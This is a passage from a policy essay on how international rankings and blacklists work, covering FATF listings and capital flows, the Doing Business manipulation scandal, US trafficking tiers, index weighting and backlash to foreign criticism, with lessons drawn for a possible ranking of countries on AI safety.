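Two other political scientists later re-examined the financial part of this argument, but not the finding that listing led to more laws, so that finding stands. They re-ran Morse's model of cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks in different countries, and then checked whether its result held in a larger sample.

The original model covered 2010 to 2015, and each observation was one country in one quarter. It controlled for inflation, growth, the exchange rate, public debt and several other things that affect lending. Many countries don't report all of these figures, and the statistical software drops any observation with a missing figure. This cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of countries that had been on a list from 47 to ten.

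| Model | Observations | Coefficient on listing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with controls | 656 | −0.157 | 0.045 |
| Same observations, no controls | 656 | −0.148 | 0.046 |
| Larger sample, no controls | 2,680 | −0.029 | 0.019 |
| Gaps in the controls filled with estimates | 2,500 | +0.047 | 0.031 |

The model uses the natural logarithm of lending, so a coefficient of −0.157 implies that a routine FATF listing would have cut lending by about 14.5% (1 − e^−0.157). That is larger than the fall in the median country's bank liabilities during the Great Recession, which was about 10%.

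Removing all the controls while keeping the same observations, as in the second row of the table, hardly changes the estimate, so the controls had little effect. The problem was the countries that had dropped out. Bringing them back shrinks the coefficient to −0.029, which isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval implied by its standard error runs from about −0.07 to +0.01, so the original −0.157 lies well outside it.

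A standard model of this type can also mislead because countries join the list at different times, so it partly compares newly listed countries with others that joined earlier and may still be adjusting. The two researchers therefore tried a newer technique that compares each batch of listed countries with countries that were never listed, then averages the results. They extended the data to 2020 and found no significant fall in lending, even several years after a listing. Lending to the listed countries also did not differ significantly from lending to the others before the listing, which counts against the idea that bankers had already left.

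Listing had no significant effect on foreign direct investment or on portfolio inflows, the foreign money that goes into tradable shares and bonds. In two of the models, less portfolio money flowed out after a listing, the opposite of capital flight. World Bank aid appeared to fall in one model that filled gaps in the data with estimates, but this effect disappeared without those estimates and under the newer technique.

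This seriously weakens the claim that the lists routinely drive money away, but it doesn't prove that they never do. The newer technique gave an average effect on quarterly bank lending of −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.43 to +0.23. That range runs from a 35% fall to a 26% rise, so it can't exclude a loss as large as Morse's. Few countries join the list in any one quarter, and the technique treats a country as still listed even after it has been removed. The larger sample gives stronger evidence against a big effect, but that result comes from a simple model without controls.

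### Why the IMF estimate is so different

By contrast, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

If a country with a GDP of $100 billion attracts $10 billion of foreign capital in a year, a fall of 7.6% of GDP would take away $7.6 billion, or about three quarters of its inflows. An effect that large in a typical listed country should be easy to see in figures on direct investment, but the re-analysis found no effect there.

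The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kida and Paetzold measure flows relative to GDP. These flows vary widely from year to year and can be very large relative to GDP in small financial centres, so a few places can strongly influence an average. Morse's model and its replication use the logarithm of bank liabilities, which measures proportional changes and reduces the influence of extreme values.

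The FATF tends to list countries with weak institutions, which investors have other reasons to avoid, and the studies also differ in how they account for this. Kida and Paetzold tried to capture those reasons by using machine learning to choose control variables from a large set of candidates. That helps only if the candidates include what investors cared about. The newer technique in the re-analysis compares changes in listed countries with changes in unlisted ones, and checks whether the two groups were already diverging before the listings. This accounts better for a country that was always unattractive to investors, but not for one that had a political crisis in the year it was listed.

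The re-analysis seems more believable about the typical country, partly because it found no effect on several different measures and partly because other evidence agrees with it. Nershi cites a study of SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers, that also found no fall in payments to grey-listed countries. But averages can hide a few countries that do badly, and they can miss harms that don't reduce total payments, such as a week's delay on a transfer or a higher fee for a family sending money home.

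### If banks don't react, why do governments?

The re-analysis also includes seven interviews about how banks decide whom to deal with, mostly with people at companies that check customers for banks. The sample is small and drawn largely from Western institutions, but the interviewees' accounts fit the statistics.

For a large bank, the FATF's lists are two among hundreds. A compliance officer in an earlier study described 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page, or about 420 lists. Specialist companies also sell banks detailed files on individual people and firms. One interviewee demonstrated software that traced the business connections of the Gambia's former dictator to a particular house in Maryland. A bank with that kind of tool gains little from learning that a whole country has "strategic deficiencies". Employees of these companies confirmed that their algorithms give the FATF's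 lists little weight. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, has a 107-question questionnaire for assessing other banks, and it doesn't mention the lists.

Governments behave as if the lists matter a great deal. One official compared the prospect of blacklisting to a gun to the head. Governments hire consultants to prepare for evaluations, and officials and industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for reforms because they feared a listing.

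The two researchers call this a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organizations for a procedure that people follow because it looks technical and sensible, without checking whether it does what they suppose. The FATF's process looks technical because it has a handbook, trained assessors and formal decisions. Banks have an obvious reason to avoid a listed country, so people assume that they do. Governments then pass laws to escape the expected damage, and observers can honestly take the new laws as evidence that the damage was real.

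"Myth" may be slightly unfair to the finance ministers. If a listing has a one-in-ten chance of cutting a country's last good connection to dollar payments, reform can be sensible insurance even though most listed countries notice nothing. Some ministers also have reason to remember the first blacklist, when the United States and its allies cut off Nauru. Nershi thinks this history helps explain why anti-laundering laws spread so fast. On that view, governments that say they fear the market are actually afraid of what powerful states might do.

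If banks reacted strongly to any clear and credible list, a new ranker of countries on AI safety could use banks' pressure on governments by publishing a good list. If governments instead fear the money-laundering lists because of the states behind them and 25 years of stories about what happens to those who resist, a new ranker would have to build up most of that fear itself. Because such fear rests on belief, it may fade once a few countries are listed and nothing happens to them.

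### Did the laws stop dirty money?

As with trafficking, passing a law doesn't guarantee that anyone enforces it. By the time Nershi wrote, 96% of states were compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. But many developing countries had never tried a case, and most had confiscated little criminal money.

Rich countries don't do much better in practice. In field experiments that Nershi cites, researchers posed as customers to see whether firms would carry out the required checks. Compliance was only 30% in the United States and 52% in Britain. In another version, the researchers mentioned the FATF while asking for a service that would break its rules, and this had no significant effect on how firms responded. Separately, using transaction records from cryptocurrency exchanges, Nershi found that countries varied in how strictly they enforced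 a new anti-laundering law. She argues that existing evaluations don't measure enforcement well.

The FATF's exit procedure is an attempt to deal with this. A country can't leave the grey list just by showing that it has passed a law, because assessors visit to check whether the reforms are working. This test is stricter than anything in the trafficking report, and it requires real cooperation from the government, which must open its files and admit the assessors. Listing evidently doesn't prevent cooperation. Even Iran, which has left most of its action plan undone since 2016 and faces countermeasures, sent the FATF progress reports in January and September 2026.

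But governments cooperate here on an agreed agenda and are removed from the list in return. The assessors also check whether the country has set up the right laws and institutions. Neither they nor anyone else has a good figure for how much money criminals laundered before and after. Some governments have learned to present convincing laws and institutions that do very little.

Building an anti-money-laundering system costs poor countries a lot, and Nershi quotes a description of these systems as a "luxury good" for developing countries. They have to rewrite criminal law, hire and train regulators, and set up a financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, created and staffed such a unit, but it had received no reports eighteen months later. FATF members designed the rules around their own financial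 systems, so the rules call for banks to record addresses and copy identity papers even in places where many people have neither.

Banks can add to the cost of a listing through de-risking. When checks on a customer cost more than the account earns, a bank may close the account, and sometimes it closes all its accounts in a country. The statistics suggest that FATF listings aren't followed by enough de-risking to show up in national totals, but the FATF is concerned enough to repeat in every round of decisions that banks should not disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances.

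In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review for listing in its new round of evaluations. It now prioritises its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It reviews countries that the United Nations classes as least developed only if they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years of observation instead of one. The change makes sense because a launderer can do more with a bank in a rich financial centre than with one in Niger. By the same reasoning, the FATF spent much of its effort for two decades on countries where success would have made little difference.

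### The lists after October 2026

The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On October 30 the FATF plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. FIN-FSA reports no additions that month, which leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Over the whole year the FATF added four countries and removed six. The black list did not change, according to a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime unit carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

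These removals show that governments do finish their plans, some of them fairly quickly. Côte d'Ivoire took two years. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reported that its exit could improve access to international finance, banking services and foreign investment. This is the usual expectation, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect large gains.

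Vietnam's record is mixed. The FATF ended an earlier period of monitoring in February 2014, citing significant progress. Vietnam came back under monitoring in June 2023 and agreed to a new plan, whose deadlines had all passed by May 2025, according to Việt Tân's *Việt Nam vẫn bị giữ lại trong danh sách "xám FATF"* (2026), a commentary on an opposition group's website. The Vietnam Banks Association (2025) reported that, by October 2025, Vietnam's central bank counted 12 of the 17 agreed actions as at least partially completed.

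A year after that count, the FATF put Vietnam "on notice" (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*) and said it would consider next steps unless it saw tangible improvements by the next plenary. Vietnam was 17 months past its deadline when it received this warning, while Myanmar was only 13 months past its own when the FATF moved it to the black list, although Vietnam had done more of the work.

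Vietnam depends heavily on foreign trade and investment, so market pressure should push it to reform faster than most countries. But it has been on the grey list for more than three years and has missed every deadline. Either the market reaction has cost it little, or its government objects to the remaining reforms more than to the financial losses.

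## How do governments and rankers manipulate a ranking?

Governments often find it easier to improve their grade than to fix the underlying problem, because rankers rarely observe the outcome they care about. For example, the State Department wants fewer people trafficked, but it looks at laws and prosecutions. The World Bank wanted poor countries to grow, but it counted the days needed to register a company.

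Governments can manipulate a ranking in four main ways. If the ranker gives credit for documents, a government can pass a law without enforcing it (paper compliance). If the ranker counts only some tasks, a minister can move staff to those tasks from the others without lying about anything. Governments can also falsify or select data, because most rankers get their figures from people whom the government can influence. Finally, they can lobby the ranker, because every ranker has to make judgement calls, such as whether a new rule counts as a reform.

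Rankers can also manipulate a ranking, because they hold the data and make the final decisions. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is the best-documented case of manipulation by both governments and rankers.

### What Doing Business counted

By its last edition, Doing Business covered 190 countries and combined scores in ten areas of business regulation. World Bank staff asked lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders about standard hypothetical cases, usually set in a country's largest city. The construction score, for example, was based only on permits for one type of warehouse.

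Measures on which less was better, such as days, fees and numbers of procedures, made up 62.5% of the Doing Business indicators, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Another 25.6% depended on whether a country had a particular law or institution. Only 11.9% were based on results observed in practice.

The score measured the burden that rules put on companies but not what the rules protect. A government could raise its score as much by dropping a useful environmental check as by dropping a pointless stamp. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization complained that the index left out protections for workers, and the Bank eventually removed its labour measures. That was also lobbying, but it probably made the index better, so pressure on a ranker isn't always manipulation.

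### What governments did to climb

The Bank published its data for several years before it ranked every country in 2006. Its staff had noticed the appeal of a single rank and wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested whether the ranking sped up reform. It tracked the cost, number of procedures, days and minimum capital required to start a company in 134 countries. It then tested whether these measures changed within each country from 2006 onward, controlling for the country's income, growth, political system, World Bank loans and previous year's figure.

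All four measures fell faster after the ranking began in 2006. But they were already falling, and when the model allowed for a steady yearly trend, only cost and procedures still showed a distinct drop. The estimates imply an immediate cut of about 5% in cost and 2% in procedures, both statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Because each year's figure builds on the last, these cuts would grow to roughly 15% and 9% over time. The Bank ranked all the countries at once, so there is no unranked group for comparison, and some other worldwide change in 2006 could have produced the same pattern. But the Bank had also introduced its grades in stages, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

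More than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in countries without a committee. They rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. They gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others.

This suggests that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. They may also just have been better at reform, and governments that set up a committee were presumably keener on reform to begin with. Doshi and colleagues tested for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it, but they did not assess whether the reforms were any good.

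India's government closely followed a ranker's checklist. Narendra Modi promised to lift the country from about 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, his officials published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. Its officials also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score, and India later climbed 30 places in one year. Modi's government also ranked India's states on a 98-point plan, and in one edition his party governed seven of the top ten states.

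Governments believed that investors paid attention to the ranking. To test whether a country's rank influences investors, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. They told some that it ranked 30th, told others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. On a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing, the group that saw 130th scored 1.1 points below the group that saw 30th and about one point below the group that saw no rank. The gap with the no-rank group shrinks to 0.6 and becomes doubtful once the analysis adjusts for the investors' backgrounds. The group that saw 30th did not score significantly higher than the group that saw no rank.

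The experiment gave people only four other facts, which makes a single number matter more, so it can't show that rankings move real money. The studies of lending to countries on the FATF's lists are a reason not to assume that they do. But if a bad rank hurts a country more than a good one helps, the governments near the bottom have the strongest reason to cheat.

Some rises in rank made little difference to companies. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison that found the rankings largely unrelated to the results of the Bank's own surveys of firms. Firms in some countries ranked poorly for construction permits got them faster than firms in better-ranked countries. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group later concluded in *Shining a Light?* that the rankings had strongly motivated reform, but that the indicators could give an incomplete picture or measure something that wasn't a priority.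 It is harder to establish how much other work ministries dropped to make room for these reforms.

### How the Bank changed its own figures

According to BusinessWorld, an outside panel of economists reported "multiple cases" in which governments had pressed people who supplied the data, such as lawyers and accountants, to change their answers. Bank staff also named several countries where they believed officials had told contributors what to write.

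The scandal that ended the ranking began in June 2020, when the Bank's own staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank paused publication that August and later hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They reported their findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

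In October 2017, the draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th in the previous edition. China's score had improved, but those of similar countries had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about China's rank for months, and the Bank needed China's support in negotiations to increase its capital.

Managers tried three ways to raise China's rank. Aides to the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate the rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average of the two, but that would have raised other countries as well.

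Finally, team leaders searched for individual figures that someone could reasonably question. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. This raised China's score by nearly one point out of 100 and moved the country up seven places, back to 78th.

One of the three changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about that law's effect, so an honest analyst might have made the same decision. The problem was that the staff knew which rank they needed and looked for judgements that would produce it. An outsider who checked the figures one at a time could easily have missed this.

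The investigators concluded that Kim's aides and Georgieva had pressured the team, but found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, as Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* reported. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in the post.

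Machen and colleagues added that they were not implying misconduct by Chinese officials, since governments often raised concerns about their rank. On this account, ordinary complaints were enough to affect the ranking because the Bank needed something from China. Anyone who ranked countries on AI safety while also asking them for accident reports and access to their laboratories would be in the same position, and would find it hardest to mark down the countries with the most useful information.

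The draft list of most-improved countries in the 2020 edition of Doing Business put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who by then supervised it, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, according to the investigators. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score enough to move it past Jordan. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

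Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that Doing Business measured. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the outside panel called selling such advice "an apparent conflict of interest". A better Saudi rank would make the Bank's advice look effective.

Azerbaijan lost points in the same edition. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied its data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had it leave out reforms in three areas anyway, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, although it lowered many other countries' scores too. Djankov maintained that his decisions made the report more accurate. He may have been right to be suspicious, since the outside panel heard of governments influencing the people who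 supplied data. But when a ranker adjusts scores on suspicion alone, the graded countries can't tell whether he is correcting for manipulation or acting on a grudge.

In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to undermine Chile's socialist government. He then retracted the claim. In *Chart of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought his accusation probably wasn't credible, but they didn't think the ranking was credible either.

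### What replaced it

The Bank ended Doing Business on September 16, 2021, the day it released the investigation, in a statement that began, "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital" (World Bank, 2021). Four days later it published the advice of the outside panel, which had recommended keeping the report but dropping the country rankings, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021). The panel also wanted the Bank to measure what governments do for businesses as well as the burdens they impose, and to stop selling advice on how to score better.

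An earlier review had recommended dropping the rankings in 2013, after pressure from China. The Bank kept them because it believed they worked.

Its replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each economy on ten topics and three "pillars": the rules, the public services that support them, and how easily firms can deal with both in practice. The Bank surveys firms as well as experts, which should make it harder for a government to score well by passing a law that nobody applies. The Bank publishes no overall rank, so a one-point change can no longer move a country seven places in a widely reported overall table. Journalists can still sort countries by any one score, and governments can still dispute a figure.

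### How weights can reverse a ranking

Changing the weights in a composite index can reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose someone scores three countries out of 100 on their AI safety laws, their inspections of AI companies and their openness to foreign testers. One version of the index gives laws half the weight because outsiders can check them most reliably. Another gives laws 40% and inspections and openness 30% each, because they do more to prevent accidents.

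| Country | Laws | Inspections | Openness | Score at 50/25/25 | Score at 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 67.5 | 63 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 64 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 80 | 62.5 | 65 |

Under the second set of weights, A and C swap places, so A is last and C is first. If the ranker always splits the remaining weight equally, the whole order reverses when laws carry three sevenths (about 43%) of the total.

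Both sets of weights are easy to defend, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to object. Country A's diplomats could gain more by arguing for the first set than by hiring inspectors. A ranker can reduce the temptation by fixing the weights before collecting the data and publishing how the order changes under other reasonable weights. If the order changes as easily as it does here, an honest ranker would put all three countries in the same tier.

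### The 2015 trafficking upgrades

The Secretary of State can overrule the experts on the US trafficking tiers, which have no weights to adjust. Malaysia fell to Tier 3 in 2014 after four years on the watch list. Just before the 2015 report came out, Congress barred fast-track approval of trade deals with Tier 3 countries, while the United States was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership with Malaysia and others. The State Department then moved Malaysia back up to the watch list, and campaigners and members of Congress accused it of doing so for the sake of the trade deal. The department also moved Cuba up from Tier 3, in the same summer that the United States and Cuba restored diplomatic relations.

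According to the Congressional Research Service, Reuters reported that diplomats disputed the trafficking office's ratings of 17 countries in 2015 and that the office won only three of the disputes, its worst record in 15 years. Disputes had covered 46% of ranked countries in 2006 and 22% in 2011, while 17 would be about 9% of the countries graded in 2015. If these counts are comparable, disputes had become less common, but the office lost most of those that remained.

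*A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* (Enos, 2015) pointed out that the State Department publicly justified Malaysia's tier by citing a rise of nearly 60% in prosecutions of traffickers. Malaysian authorities found mass graves of suspected trafficking victims only after the reporting period closed in March 2015. An assistant secretary of state said that Malaysia's handling of that year's migrant crisis would count toward its 2016 grade. That timing explains why the graves did not affect the 2015 tier, but not why the department's own experts, who would have known the prosecution figures, still wanted Tier 3.

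The head of the trafficking office told senators in 2017 that the "vast majority" of staff recommendations for the 2016 report had been unanimous. That is reassuring about most countries, but political pressure is most likely in the few cases where staff disagree.

In January 2019 Congress reduced the department's discretion by shortening the time a country can spend on the watch list and requiring a detailed explanation of every change of tier, tied to concrete actions and the minimum standards. It also set a one-year limit for some countries that return to the list from Tier 3. The Congressional Research Service thought this would restrict how the department could grade Malaysia the following year. But a secretary who wants to spare an ally can still promote it to ordinary Tier 2, which has no time limit.

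Congress also stopped the State Department from putting a country on the watch list merely because it had promised to act. Such promises had let governments comply on paper with little effort. China moved up from Tier 3 in 2014 after committing to abolish its "re-education through labor" camps. A year later, the department acknowledged that the authorities had moved prisoners to other facilities where they still had to work, but it did not change China's grade. Burma avoided Tier 3 in 2014 through a waiver based on a written plan. The department justified the 2015 waiver in the same words, and Enos inferred that the government had not carried out the plan.

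A government can comply only on paper without meaning to deceive anyone. Niger's idle financial intelligence unit may have been an honest attempt to meet the FATF's standards, but a ranker would find it hard to tell from a distance whether a government had made such an attempt or had never meant to act.

### Can a law passed for a grade still do good?

Defenders of rankings reply that a law passed for the wrong reason can still be useful, because a later government, a determined prosecutor or a victim's lawyer can use it. Kelley and Simmons make a similar point about trafficking laws.

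Malaysia offers some support. It identified 1,558 trafficking victims in 2016, up from 305 the year before, according to *The Case for Reforming the Trafficking in Persons Report* (Enos, 2017). But it convicted only 33 traffickers that year, and no Malaysian over the mass graves. The rise also came after Malaysia's upgrade, so it could reflect pressure to justify the better grade, or better policing unrelated to the tiers.

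The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed research on whether what the Doing Business index measured was associated with better economic results. It found significant associations but could not establish that the reforms caused the results. Good governance might explain both simpler rules and faster growth.

The reply is more convincing for some reforms than for others. When a government abolishes a licence or a minimum capital requirement, companies benefit at once, without further work by officials. A law against trafficking has no effect until police and prosecutors enforce it, and a law that requires companies to test their AI models would need inspectors who understand the tests.

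## When does a public grade provoke resentment or retaliation?

A government that dislikes its grade may get angry instead of reforming or manipulating the ranking. Usually a minister protests that the grade is unfair or political. Protest does the ranker little harm, and it often comes from governments that later do much of what the ranker asked. It is more serious when a government stops cooperating, which may mean refusing a visit from assessors, withholding data or leaving the body that judges it. Outsiders can usually check whether a government has done any of these.

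There is much more evidence about protest than about lost cooperation. Political scientists have run survey experiments on how citizens react to foreign criticism and analysed tens of thousands of recommendations that governments made to one another at the United Nations. The evidence on lost cooperation comes mostly from individual cases, and in several of them the grade may not have been the cause.

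### Why criticism can backfire

Most of the theory comes from research on human rights, where campaigners have long tried to shame governments into reform. *Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder 2019) starts from psychologists' distinction between guilt and shame. Guilt is about a bad action, which a person can stop or make up for, while shame is about a flaw in the person, which may seem impossible to fix.

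People also draw self-esteem from the groups they belong to. The psychologist Henri Tajfel assigned people at random to meaningless groups and found that they favoured their own members, even when this left their group with less overall. When foreigners condemn a country, its citizens may therefore feel personally insulted, and politicians can gain support by defying the critics.

Some shamed governments become defiant, while others deny the problem and hide it. Snyder cites research in which governments criticized for repression responded by changing their methods and victims. For AI safety, hiding problems would probably do more harm than defiance.

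One of his examples is from Kenya, where British churches campaigned against female genital cutting in the 1920s and 1930s. In one area the clergy discussed the practice with their parishioners, and by the end of the century the rate of cutting had fallen to 35%. In another they shamed and excommunicated people, and the rate stayed at around 60%. The contrast fits the theory, but comparing two places over some seventy years can't establish what caused the difference.

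It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to rankings. Snyder defines shaming as criticism that attacks a group's identity, and he places numerical rankings near the milder end of the scale, with factual reports. A low score for company registration probably humiliates few people. But a ranking compares a country with its neighbours and rivals, and Snyder advises rankers to compare it with its own past instead. A ranker might then report that a government inspected 12 AI companies this year and five last year, without adding that it ranked 31st. This would be more tactful but would give up the competition between states that Kelley and Simmons think gives rankings much of their power.

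Terman (2023), in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, puts more weight on the relationship between the two governments. A government that criticises a friend risks a useful relationship, so the friend's officials can tell that it is serious, and they have something to lose if they ignore it. A government that criticises a rival risks little. The rival's officials assume that the critic wants to damage them, and giving way would look like surrender. UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires* describes the resulting dilemma, which is that governments shame others most often where it is least likely to work.

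### Friends and rivals at the United Nations

The best data on this theory come from the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member periodically answers for its human rights record. Other governments make recommendations but give no grade, and the government under review must declare publicly which recommendations it accepts.

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. They measured how friendly two countries were partly by how similarly those countries voted in the UN General Assembly. They adjusted for the subject of each recommendation, how much it demanded, and each country's general tendency to make or accept recommendations.

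Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, many of which were just praise, but only 56% of those that demanded a specific change. Friendly governments made milder recommendations, but when they did criticise, the government under review was more likely to accept. If the two governments' voting records were one standard deviation closer, the chance of acceptance was six percentage points higher, or eight points for the most demanding recommendations. Governments also accepted more recommendations from countries that sold them weapons. The results for aid donors were inconsistent, and the effect of a formal alliance disappeared once the model included voting records.

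These are modest effects, and they concern promises. Terman and Voeten cite a count in which governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted, and 19% of the rest, about two and a half years after the review. Suppose those rates also hold for demanding recommendations, and that acceptance itself explains the difference:

- Extra acceptances per 100 recommendations from a closer critic: 8
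- Extra recommendations carried out: 8 × (0.48 − 0.19) ≈ 2.3

Even this overstates the effect, since governments presumably accept the things they already intend to do. A friendlier critic would help, but wouldn't win over a resistant government.

Part of the difference may also come from what friends and rivals choose to criticise. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Byun found that governments tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive topics that threaten the target regime's power and legitimacy, and friends on safer ones. Terman and Voeten adjusted for eight broad subjects, but within each subject a rival could still choose demands that the target government would refuse from anyone.

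How well the trafficking tiers serve as a model depends partly on their subject. Recommendations on women, children and trafficking were among the easiest for governments to accept. Among the most demanding recommendations, those on these subjects were 16 points more likely to succeed than the comparison group, while those on migration were 12 to 14 points less likely. The American trafficking report may therefore have met less resistance than a report on a more sensitive subject would. AI is likely to be more sensitive, at least where governments see it as a source of military power.

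Criticism can influence a government even when it comes from a country that isn't a friend. Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from countries with better human rights records than their own. A small country with strict AI rules and no leading laboratory might therefore have some influence in Beijing or Washington, although it would lack the inside knowledge to judge Chinese or American models.

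### How China handles foreign criticism

In some experiments, people who read foreign criticism became more critical of their own government, but in others, including ones in China and Israel, they became more supportive. In all of these experiments, researchers showed the criticism to some people who would never have chosen to read it.

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, tested whether this affected the results. In June 2021 he asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read: one about American condemnation of China's response to Covid-19, one about foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, or one about monster movies losing their appeal. Just over a third chose the condemnation article. He then randomly gave each person either the condemnation article or the movie article, regardless of their choice.

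People who had wanted to read the criticism hardly changed their views. Those who had chosen another article were more nationalist on average, and their views moved closer to their government's.

| Opinion | Change among people who had not chosen the criticism (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the central government | +3.0 |
| Satisfaction with local government | +4.8 |
| Belief that China is the best country in the world | +3.2 |
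| Belief that China is democratic | +5.2 |
| Approval of how the authorities handled Covid-19 | Close to 0 |
| Support for independent inquiries into that response | +5 to +6 |

The last row is unexpected because people rallied to their government but also became more willing to have it investigated, including by the United Nations. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that they may have wanted an inquiry to prove the critics wrong. This is mildly encouraging for cooperation, since annoyance at the critic did not make people hostile to investigators. But the experiment did not include the officials who decide whether China admits foreign assessors.

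The changes are small, and he measured them right after people had read a single article. The sample came from an online panel that was younger, more urban and better educated than the Chinese population. But the experiment may understate the backlash, because everyone had already seen a headline about the American criticism, including those who then read about monster movies.

He advises critics who fear a backlash to avoid publicising their criticism widely in the target country. That would be awkward for a ranker, because rankings are supposed to work partly through wide publicity. In China, the government also heavily influences how far the news spreads.

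In *Hostile Forces*, Gruffydd-Jones (2022) shows that Beijing censors some foreign criticism and publicizes the rest. When the campaign group Reporters Without Borders ranked China 175th of 180 countries for press freedom, the authorities suppressed the news. But in 2016, Chinese state media covered a human rights prize for the jailed Uighur academic Ilham Tohti that received little attention in the Western press, calling it a "blasphemy and mockery of human rights".

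He expects Chinese citizens to become defensive when criticism comes from a geopolitical opponent at a tense time, when it concerns the integrity of the nation, or when it repeats general attacks without new information about specific abuses. An American ranking of countries on AI safety would come from China's main opponent, and a rank alone would contain few specifics. A report of a particular fault in a named Chinese model would at least give engineers something to fix.

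The Chinese government has sometimes given way to foreign pressure when it wanted something in return. In September 1993 it released Wei Jingsheng, then the country's best-known dissident, six months before his sentence ended. Gruffydd-Jones notes in a study of political prisoners that this was nine days before the vote on the host of the 2000 Olympics, which Beijing was bidding for. Wei credited foreign pressure with helping to free him, according to Inkstick's *Protest Projection Part II*. But Beijing lost the vote, and the police detained him again the following year. Another dissident, Liu Xiaobo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 but died in custody.

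### The tax haven lists

When small states objected to the lists of tax havens, they complained mainly that the rankers did not apply the same rules to themselves.

In June 2000 the OECD named 35 places as tax havens. It gave them about a year to promise reforms and threatened to list those that refused as uncooperative havens, which could face penalties. Six others, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, had avoided being named by promising reforms in advance.

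Barbados and other small states replied that a club of mostly rich countries was judging them by standards they had no part in writing. They also pointed to Switzerland and Luxembourg, two OECD members with strict bank secrecy, which had declined to endorse the project and were not on the list. Many of the governments that promised reforms did so on the condition that OECD members do the same.

The protest led the OECD to change its demands. In May 2001 the US Treasury withdrew its support for parts of the project, and the OECD then dropped its objection to some tax breaks and focused on openness and information exchange. By April 2002 only seven places were on its list of uncooperative tax havens. The OECD had also brought several of the small states into a working group, where they helped draft a model agreement for exchanging tax information.

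The two sides ended up negotiating a standard together, so cooperation turned out better than their angry exchanges suggested. The OECD had less success with compliance, as the havens signed few agreements to exchange information until 2009, when the G20, a group of the largest economies, threatened sanctions during the financial crisis. It is hard to know how much the original list contributed, because the small states had a powerful ally in Washington for part of the dispute.

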